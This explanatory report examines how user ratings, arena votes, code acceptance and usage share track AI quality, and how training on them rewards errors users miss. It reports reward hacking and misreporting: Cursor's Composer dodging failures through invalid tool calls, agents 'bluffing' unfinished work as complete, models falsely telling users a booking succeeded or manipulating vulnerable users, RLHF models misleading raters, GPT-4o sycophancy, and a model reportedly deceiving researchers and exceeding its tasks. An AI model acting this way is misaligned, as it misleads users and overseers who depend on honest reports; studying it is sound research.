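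The audit of July 2026 gives some reason to think that votes on expert prompts reflect factual accuracy. It found that Grok became much less factual with the 4.1 series, while Opus 4.5 was the most factual version of Claude Opus until version 4.8. Votes on expert prompts had favored Opus over Grok, which is consistent with those findings. But this is only one pair, which LMArena chose as a striking contrast, and Opus may have won for other reasons. Asking voters about their qualifications, or having specialists check a sample of the votes, would provide a firmer test.

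### Voters' rising standards

What voters reward can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tested this with 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs of models that had stayed the same throughout, such as dated versions that their developers had promised not to alter, so any change in the verdicts on a pair was probably not caused by the models.

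The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise remained after the researchers accounted for prompt language and difficulty, and for changes to the website.

Returning voters, whom the study identified by their network addresses, became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting cannot explain the whole rise. New voters also started with higher standards than earlier newcomers, perhaps because they were already used to better AI elsewhere. Seeing one strong model didn't make people harsher in their next vote, which suggests their standards rose gradually.

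Voters' choices between two models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes on the same pairs kept rising. This is reassuring for rankings, which depend mainly on votes that pick a winner. But companies that tracked only how often users rejected their models would have thought that 17 of the 18 models with enough votes to study separately were getting worse, although none had changed.

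The study used the votes themselves to decide which model was stronger, so the stable choices don't show that voters were choosing correctly. The result would have been the same if voters had always preferred the model whose answers looked better.

The study also doesn't show why voters became harsher. They may have noticed a larger share of the errors, or noticed the same share and become less willing to accept them. If they were noticing more, one might expect the more accurate model in each pair to win a growing share of the votes, but the models' accuracy is unknown. The researchers suggest showing people answers with known flaws, which would separate the two explanations.

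## Thumbs-up ratings, accepted work and usage share

Outside arenas, companies have to infer what users think of an assistant from the thumbs-up ratings they give, the code they accept and keep, and the models they return to.

### Who presses the button

Programmers at Google seldom rate the coding assistant in their editor. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 of them through about 6,300 conversations with it over nine weeks. The programmers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only 2% of those conversations, and on 0.6% of all turns. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages.

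Such low rates would matter little if the people who rated were a random sample of users. The total becomes biased if satisfied and dissatisfied users are not equally likely to press the button:

share of thumbs-up = s × r₁ / (s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂)

If satisfied users give a thumbs-up and dissatisfied users a thumbs-down, the thumbs-up share of ratings is sr₁ / (sr₁ + (1 − s)r₂), where s is the share of users who are satisfied, and r₁ and r₂ are the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user, respectively, give a rating. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. About 89% of users were satisfied if dissatisfied users were twice as likely to rate, but only 66% were if satisfied users were twice as likely to rate.

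Despite this bias, the model with more satisfied users also gets the higher share of thumbs-up if the ratio of r₁ to r₂ is the same for both models. But a model can change the ratio. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied with a plain assistant and 75% with a friendly one, and that the friendly one's warm goodbyes make its satisfied users twice as likely to rate. If all other users are equally likely to rate, the plain assistant gets 80% thumbs-up and the friendly one 86%.

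The messages users type are more negative than their button ratings. When Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of programmers' follow-up messages, about 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive. Programmers usually have more reason to complain than to praise, because a complaint can get them a better answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 paper, similarly found positive feedback to be rare. It appeared in only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often just leave.

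Typed complaints are more common than button presses but harder to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes them as a noisy learning signal and considers whether badly written requests or refusals might also cause them. Nam and colleagues' sentiment labels matched human judgement in 75% of the 150 messages checked. They warn that a correct answer may frustrate a user who doesn't understand it.

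Less is known about who gives ratings. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons. Of the 78 respondents who had never given feedback, a third didn't know they could. More than three quarters of all respondents felt confident that they could judge systems like ChatGPT, but the survey didn't test whether they were right. Frequent users might notice more errors because they know how the assistant tends to behave, or fewer because they have come to trust it.

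At the time, ChatGPT users also couldn't change a rating after submitting it. Someone who gave the duplicate-removing script a thumbs-up and discovered a month later that customers were missing could not withdraw the rating.

Ratings can still help make a model more accurate. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI collected answers that ChatGPT users had reported as untrue, added comparisons labelled by its own raters, and used both to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts than GPT-3.5. A report of a particular false statement is far more informative than the absence of a report, because the user has detected an error.

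### Training a model on hearts

Han and colleagues tested what happens when a company trains a chatbot directly on users' reactions. They first used a million past messages from Meta's chatbot to build a reward model that predicts whether a message will receive a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how many hearts users gave, so developers could predict quite accurately how users would react to a new version.

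The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts: none, 0.1 and 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The smaller weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. If the starting rate was 0.1%, a 28% increase is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

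The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Users often give a heart as they end a friendly conversation, and when training strongly rewarded hearts, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The reward model also tended to give proper refusals lower scores, because people seldom give them hearts. In a better-known case, OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, user feedback contributed to making the model overly agreeable.

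Hearts are some evidence that the chatbot was useful. People who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week later, and Han and colleagues found that the rewards for hearts and helpfulness generally rose together. But the helpfulness reward came from annotators' preferences, so it doesn't measure correctness either. Hearts were most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, so they are probably a poor guide to code quality. Han and colleagues recommend using their reward model to approve new versions only alongside separate checks, including one for factual accuracy.

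### Thumbs-up for conversations that may mislead

Users may also approve of a conversation that leaves them worse off. Sharma and colleagues call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it leads people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to have such an effect. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one step.

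The researchers then compared the share of thumbs-up in these conversations with the average for all rated ones:

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs | Above average |
| Moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements | Above average |
| Moderate or severe potential to distort actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
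| Signs of a value judgement that wasn't the user's own | Well below average |
| Signs of an action against the user's values | Well below average |

We would expect this pattern if users penalise harm only when they notice it. Someone who lost a friend over a message Claude wrote for them knows that something went wrong, while someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory doesn't.

However, the last three rows partly reflect how Sharma and colleagues identified these cases. They treated remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of a false belief, and remarks such as "it wasn't me" as signs of an action the user regretted. Grateful users press thumbs-up more often than regretful ones, whatever caused the gratitude or regret.

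This problem is smaller in the first three rows, and the pattern was similar across subjects. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. They may have liked these conversations for their warmth or detail rather than for the parts that could mislead them.

The finding also has limited relevance to code. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude use, fewer than 1% of conversations about software had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. Distorted beliefs came mostly from Claude agreeing with what users already thought, seldom from invented facts. The finding is therefore more relevant to an assistant that agrees too readily that standing desks cure back pain than to one that invents a study.

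A model trained on human preferences does not necessarily pick up this bias. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected among them using one of Anthropic's reward models, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

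### Accepting a suggestion

Programmers who accept a suggested line of code put it into their own work, so they have more reason to care about it than an arena voter does. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned this decision into a vote. Its free extension for the code editor VS Code shows suggestions from two models, one above the other in random order. The programmer presses Tab to accept the upper one or Shift+Tab for the lower one, or ignores both and keeps typing. Like BigCodeArena, the extension shows neither suggestion until both are ready.

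In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared. In that time, a programmer can read a few lines and spot a misspelt variable, but cannot run the code on a file with blank email fields.

A programmer can also accept a suggestion without believing it is right. If nine lines out of ten are usable, correcting the tenth may be faster than typing all ten. Chi and colleagues regard this as an advantage of votes over automated tests, which usually give no credit for code that almost works. People also reject good suggestions that arrive late. The longer a pair of suggestions took to appear, the less likely users were to accept either. Acceptance therefore shows that the suggestion seemed useful at that moment, after a quick look.

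Copilot Arena's ranking had a correlation of 0.1 or less with three sets of automated tests, compared with 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking. The weak correlation with the tests could mean that quick votes miss faults that tests catch. But each comparison included at most ten models, so the true correlation could be quite different. The tasks also differed. Only 18% of Copilot Arena's requests involved the kind of algorithm problems common in coding tests, and changing the type of task had a large effect on which models won.

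### What later changes add

Chi and colleagues suggested that future arenas also measure whether accepted code stays in the program. This gives people more time to find errors. If a programmer has a chance h of discovering a fault in any given week, the detection rate after t weeks is

d(t) = 1 − (1 − h)^t

With h = 10%, it takes 11 weeks for the detection rate to pass two thirds, the threshold in the example of the two assistants. With h = 1%, it takes more than two years. Waiting therefore helps a great deal with faults that cause visible trouble, but very little with a script that quietly deletes one customer record a month.

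Deletion is also an ambiguous sign of whether code was wrong. Programmers delete correct code when plans change, and may rewrite it only because they prefer different variable names. They also keep wrong code when nobody runs it. Comparing two models can average out the effects of changed plans and personal preference if both models do the same kind of work, but it cannot reveal faults that nobody found.

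Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its models on whether users accept their output and on what users do afterwards. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training the autocomplete model on which suggestions users accept and reject, in a system that handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses to Cursor's coding agent, Composer, into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

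In a comparison between versions of Composer, this training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code and dissatisfied replies 3.13% less common. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may partly explain the drop in dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to avoid bad ratings without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

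Jackson and colleagues argue that fooling people who are trying to get work done is harder than gaming a benchmark, so attempts to cheat are discovered. This is plausible for an agent that stops writing code, but less so for faults that take time to appear, because users usually respond within an hour of an edit and the next version may be released the same day.

### Agent Arena

When people choose their own model, its ratings depend on who chose it. A model popular with beginners may get easy tasks and grateful users, while experts give another model their hardest problems. Agent Arena, the ranking of agents that Arena launched in June 2026, removes this difference by drawing a model at random for each session. It then estimates

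effect of a model = its average result − the average result of a model drawn at random

Over many sessions, every model gets a similar mix of users and tasks. Arena calculates this effect separately for several signals and averages them. It began with five and has revised some of them since, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records. A further update on 18 November changed the set of signals and their definitions again and introduced an Agent Arena Index. The table shows the five original signals, with the changes up to October:

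| Signal | What counts in the model's favour | Depends on the user noticing errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last verdict on the task is "approve" | Yes |
| Praise against complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints | Yes |
| Steerability | At first, the user accepts the fix after a correction; since September, also needing fewer corrections | Yes |
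| Error recovery | At first, quick recovery from a failed command; since October, few failed commands | No |
| Tool errors | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | No |

Random assignment doesn't help users notice errors. Suppose that users approve all correct work, and also all wrong work in which they notice no error. If a model is right on a share c of tasks, its confirmed success rate is

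1 − (1 − c) × d

Assistant A in the earlier example was right on 70% of tasks and B on 50%. If users notice one error in ten, they approve 97% of A's work and 95% of B's. If they notice nine in ten, they approve 73% and 55%. A leads in both cases, but an experimenter would need about 1,500 sessions per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap, and about 110 for the larger one. Arena had 128,244 agent sessions in one week, which is enough to detect small gaps.

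The ranking can change if B's errors are harder to notice than A's. When users notice 10% of A's errors but only 5% of B's, they approve 97% of A's work and 97.5% of B's. B ranks first whenever the share of its errors that users notice is less than 60% of the share for A. More randomisation cannot correct this because both assistants already have the same mix of users and tasks.

Random assignment also doesn't control which users press "approve". If a cheerful agent makes satisfied users more likely to press it, the agent's confirmed success rises, just as the friendly assistant's share of thumbs-up does.

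Arena's steerability score shows how hard it is to build a fair measure from users' corrections. At first, Arena looked only at whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. An agent that fixed 18 of 20 mistakes would have scored 90%, while one that made only two and fixed one would have scored 50%. Since September, Arena has judged every turn it can, so an agent also gets credit for work that needs no correction. This is fairer to careful agents, but it may also give agents credit for errors that users don't notice.

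The two signals that don't depend on users still don't show whether the work is correct. For example, the script that deletes customers without an email address runs without errors and calls no tools that don't exist. Arena's original rules could also make agents look worse for checking their work, because they sometimes counted a proper test as a failed command. In October, Arena replaced those rules with an AI judge that considers the purpose of each command. The judge may also make mistakes, but they don't depend on what the user noticed.

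Arena also found that agents sometimes leave part of a request undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who is fooled may approve the task, praise the agent and correct nothing, so one bluff can improve all three signals that depend on users.

### What usage share measures

To separate quality from the other reasons why people use a model, economists often use a formula much like the Bradley-Terry model:

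log(A's share / B's share) = quality gap − α × price gap + other differences

Here α is how strongly users respond to price, and the other differences include speed, novelty and which model is the default. Quality in this formula means quality as users perceive it, so it leaves out errors they never discover.

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Its usage study, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 100 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. It found that models that cost 10% less were used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, 2025) estimated that a 10% price cut raises demand by slightly more than 10% in the short run. Both findings can be true because cheaper models are often weaker, so comparing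 different models hides some of the effect of price.

New models also attract people who want to try them. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that use of a new model on OpenRouter rises quickly and levels off within weeks, so a high share in the first week may mostly reflect curiosity. Fradkin also found that many apps use several models at once. Their developers can compare models on their own work, so their choices are better informed than those of someone who has tried only one.

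Defaults affect usage share because many people never change them. Cursor offers Composer through a setting called Auto, which chooses the model for the user, so some of Composer's use reflects Cursor's choice of model.

Counting tokens adds another problem, because a model's failures can increase its use. In the study at Google, conversations with negative messages lasted about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones. Arena found that some models with low listed prices cost more to use because they took more steps or users needed more turns to get what they wanted. A model that needs three attempts can therefore have a larger share of tokens than one that succeeds on the first.

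Reviews give some idea of why people choose a tool. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *"My productivity is boosted, but ..."*, read 361 reviews of 32 AI coding extensions for VS Code. Users valued accurate suggestions and complained about redundant, incomplete or buggy ones, so correctness matters to them. They also cared about price, ease of setup, how much of their code the assistant took into account, and how much it slowed down their computer. Novices were more positive than experienced developers, which might be because they notice fewer errors or because they have more to gain from help.

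The ten most popular of the 1,085 AI extensions that Lyu and colleagues identified accounted for 86% of installations. This share is hard to read as a measure of quality, because people tend to install what they have heard of, and the count includes those who tried an extension once and gave up.

Satisfaction is weakly linked to continued use. In the Google study, programmers whose messages were more positive in the first four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15. Other factors accounted for most of the variation in who came back.

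### Whether experience corrects users' beliefs

Continued use would become a better measure of an assistant's quality over time if people learned from experience how well it works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied a related judgment, how AI affects working time, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to reduce their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

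The developers were experts judging their own work, and time is easier to observe than a hidden bug. Yet doing the tasks hardly changed their belief that the tools saved time. A company that had asked them whether the tools helped, or checked whether they kept using them, would have reached the same conclusion.

In METR's February 2026 follow-up, by contrast, developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though the margins of error for both included no change. METR considered the figures unreliable because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the true saving was larger. The belief that AI saves time may therefore have become correct, but mainly because the tools improved.

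Later outcomes can also support users' judgement. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. If developers had been accepting much worse code, that share would probably have risen.

But a reversal also requires someone to notice a problem. If 4% of changes have a serious fault and the firm finds half of them, it reverses 2%. If the extra work leaves reviewers less time, so that 6% have a serious fault and the firm finds a third of them, it still reverses 2%. The stable share of reversed changes is good evidence against a large increase in obvious faults, but weaker evidence about hidden ones.

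More code also doesn't mean much more software for users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. The extra code wasn't necessarily wrong, since teams still have to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it. But a company that counted accepted code would have seen a far larger benefit than one that counted finished releases.

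## How ratings enter training and release decisions

The usual way to train a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. The developer collects comparisons. The model answers a request twice, and a person picks the better answer. A user who wants to remove duplicate customers might pick the tidy script that deletes people without an email address.
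2. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that learns to give higher scores to the answers people picked, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. This is where an unnoticed error becomes a reward. The data contain only the user's choice, so the reward model learns that scripts like the tidy one are good.
3. The developer trains the original model against the reward model. The original model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and each adjustment makes high-scoring answers more likely.
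4. The developer repeats the process with the new model. If users rejected the errors they noticed, the new model makes fewer of those, so a larger share of its remaining errors are ones that users miss.

Training can turn a small majority into a near certainty. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Under the standard form of this penalty, the best the model can do is

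odds after training = odds before training × (odds in the votes)^β

where β is what Shapira and colleagues call the optimisation pressure. A larger β lets the model drift further in pursuit of reward. Suppose that the model at first writes the faulty tidy script and a correct plain one equally often. Of the users who don't notice the fault, 60% prefer the tidy script, and everyone who notices it votes for the plain one.

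| Detection rate | Votes for the faulty script | How often the model writes it after training, β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 69% | 83% |
| 1/6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1% | below 0.1% |

If users notice more than one error in six, training makes the faulty script rarer, and strong pressure almost eliminates it. This threshold is much lower than the two thirds in the example of the two assistants because every vote here compares a correct script with a faulty one. Real data also include many comparisons between two correct answers or two wrong ones. From these, the reward model learns which other qualities users like, such as presentation, and it may then reward wrong answers for the same qualities.

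### An experiment with paid raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this kind of training affects false approvals on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it solved an algorithm problem, and its program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, an average of 34.

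For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few ratings to do the same for programming, so they designed a reward that imitated the raters. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the set. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

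Thirty-five people rated the reading answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience rated the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval of all outputs | False approvals before | False approvals after |
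|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training, although correctness barely improved. The share of wrong outputs that they approved rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 in programming. In programming, the share of wrong outputs that raters caught therefore fell from about 70% to 52%. In the example of the two assistants, the more accurate one narrowly leads when raters catch 70% of wrong outputs but trails when they catch 52%.

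The raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. The trained model gave more consistent arguments and more convincing-looking evidence for its wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass simple tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and wrong outputs fooled raters far less often than they did after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the rise in false approvals.

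### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading models had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 before passing them to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

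They then reran the version based on arena votes with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned step by step. They gave both this model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human ratings, the other reading experiment, or the programming experiment. The programming experiment's code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model to short programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

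A second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that cutting long texts is common in training software and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article.

Hiding the passage from the rater fairly represents a quick voter who never opens the source, but that doesn't justify hiding it from the model, because an assistant that answers from a document has normally read it. The rerun showed the passage to both, so it didn't test the case most like a real research assistant, where the model can read the source and the rater doesn't.

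The original raters were misled, so the experiment is still evidence that models become more convincing when training cannot reward correctness. The rerun shows that a reward learned from people's preferences can also make a model much more accurate if the reward model has enough information to judge.

### Training on arena votes in 2026

In a newer experiment, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, each trained an assistant from the same base model. Visitors to a website compared the assistants without knowing which was which, and voted. Each agent then received the comparisons that involved its own assistant (213 to 276 per agent), along with the votes, and had three more days to improve it.

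The researchers measured progress against an assistant that Nvidia had made from the same base model. After adjustment for length and formatting, eight of the ten assistants improved relative to it in a second round of votes, and the median gain was 28 points. Benchmark results hardly changed, with the median assistant closing only another 2% of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's assistant.

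Before the extra training, assistants with better benchmark results also tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of about 0.7. But the changes in ratings afterwards were unrelated to the changes in benchmark results. Ratings could therefore help tell a strong assistant from a weak one, but they did not show which assistant had become more capable.

One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its assistant to write more. The median answer from the assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its rating relative to Nvidia's assistant rose 172 points, but its benchmark progress rose only 4 percentage points. Many of its earlier answers had probably been too short to help, so some of the rating gain was deserved. Another assistant's rating rose 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. Agents also used the votes to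 find unfinished answers, needless refusals and repetition, which users have good reason to dislike and most benchmarks don't measure.

The assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters, while its benchmark progress fell by 18 percentage points. Much of the fall occurred because its answers no longer followed the format the benchmarks require, but the assistant also gave considerably more help with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues caution that their results don't isolate the effect of the votes, because the agents also had extra time and computing power.

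### Training on simulated thumbs-up

A thumbs-up button gives a developer ratings of single responses instead of comparisons between responses, and some training methods can use those ratings directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

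In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried to book, or to discourage the user from travelling. A real traveller would eventually discover the missing booking, but probably after rating the conversation.

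In another setting, users described a harmful desire, and some rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged those users and gave the rest proper advice. The researchers deliberately described the 2% as gullible or dependent, so such users may be harder to recognise in practice. But the result shows that a good average rating can hide serious harm to a few people.

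Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced this behaviour, although the model did better on safety tests. Using AI judges to remove problematic conversations from the data worked better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers told these users how to react, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users reward such behaviour. Carroll, who worked on both this study and the critique of Wen's experiment, doubts in the critique that ordinary training on paid raters' judgements misleads people as much as Wen and colleagues found, but accepts that training on users' feedback has already misled people in a real product.

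### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data.

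Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI still says thumbs ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and tried the update with a small number of users, and both sets of results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users liked it.

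OpenAI then monitored use of the model and user feedback, and decided within two days that something was wrong. User feedback contributed both to the mistake and to its discovery. Users can see a sycophantic tone in the answer itself, so it is easier to notice than a false claim or a hidden bug.

Afterwards, OpenAI changed its rules so that problems such as hallucination, deception or an unsuitable personality can block a release, even if user tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and promised to give hands-on testing more weight.

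### User ratings at OpenAI since then

OpenAI had used such ratings before the April update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, *Wall Street Journal*, December 2025) describes how the company trained earlier versions of GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. According to people who worked on the model, versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But one version did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously in the arena.

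This comes close to directly testing whether votes can diverge from ability, but it relies on unnamed employees' recollections, and the article gives no scores. Voters may also have had good reasons to prefer those versions, since most people don't ask a chatbot for help with hard science.

OpenAI has told the *Journal* that it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. In the same month, however, chief executive Sam Altman asked staff to make "better use of user signals" and named first place in the arena as a goal. Altman had restored GPT-4o for paying customers after users complained that GPT-5 was colder. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI considered the preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users choose how warm they wanted ChatGPT to be.

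Feedback can also direct developers to factual errors. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. A test built from such reports is useful because the errors are real and mattered enough for someone to complain, but it contains few of the errors that users miss.

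### Private tests and Llama 4

Ratings also influence which version a developer releases. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues argued that Arena's rules gave large companies an advantage by letting them test many versions privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before Llama 4. As the earlier arithmetic showed, choosing the highest-rated of so many versions can favour appearance much more than correctness.

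The large companies also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while the providers of 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. To test how Arena data affects performance, they trained a small model on different mixtures of data. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of questions taken from Arena, when trained without Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its results on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

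LMArena replied that private testing helps developers find the version its community likes best, and that it publishes scores only for models the companies release. It also pointed out that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain from human voters. That objection is correct, but the experiment still shows that a model can get much better at answering the kind of questions arena users ask without learning more facts.

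The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much a model's rank can depend on which version is tested. Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place in the arena. A note on Meta's chart disclosed that this rank belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. People could not download that version, and the one Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules.

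A gap of 30 places is far too large to be luck, so a company can move a model a long way up the ranking by adapting it to voters. The ranks don't show which version made fewer errors, though. The same voters who liked the tuned version also gave the released version its low rank once they could compare it fairly.

### Pressures in the other direction

Developers can reward a model without relying on users to notice errors. They can run its programs against tests, or have software check each step of a mathematical proof. A proof checker will reject an invalid proof however well the model presents it. Tests are less strict, as *SpecBench* showed, and Wen's programming model learned to pass two simple tests without its programs becoming more correct. A developer may have no automatic test for a research answer that omits the largest trial on standing desks.

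Developers also employ experts to rate answers, who can spend longer than a user would and look for specific faults. OpenAI says it balances user feedback with expert review. But payment and experience don't ensure accurate ratings. Wen's raters had both, along with ten minutes per program, and they still approved almost half of the wrong programs the model wrote after training.

Internal tests can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the model had failed to meet safety standards.

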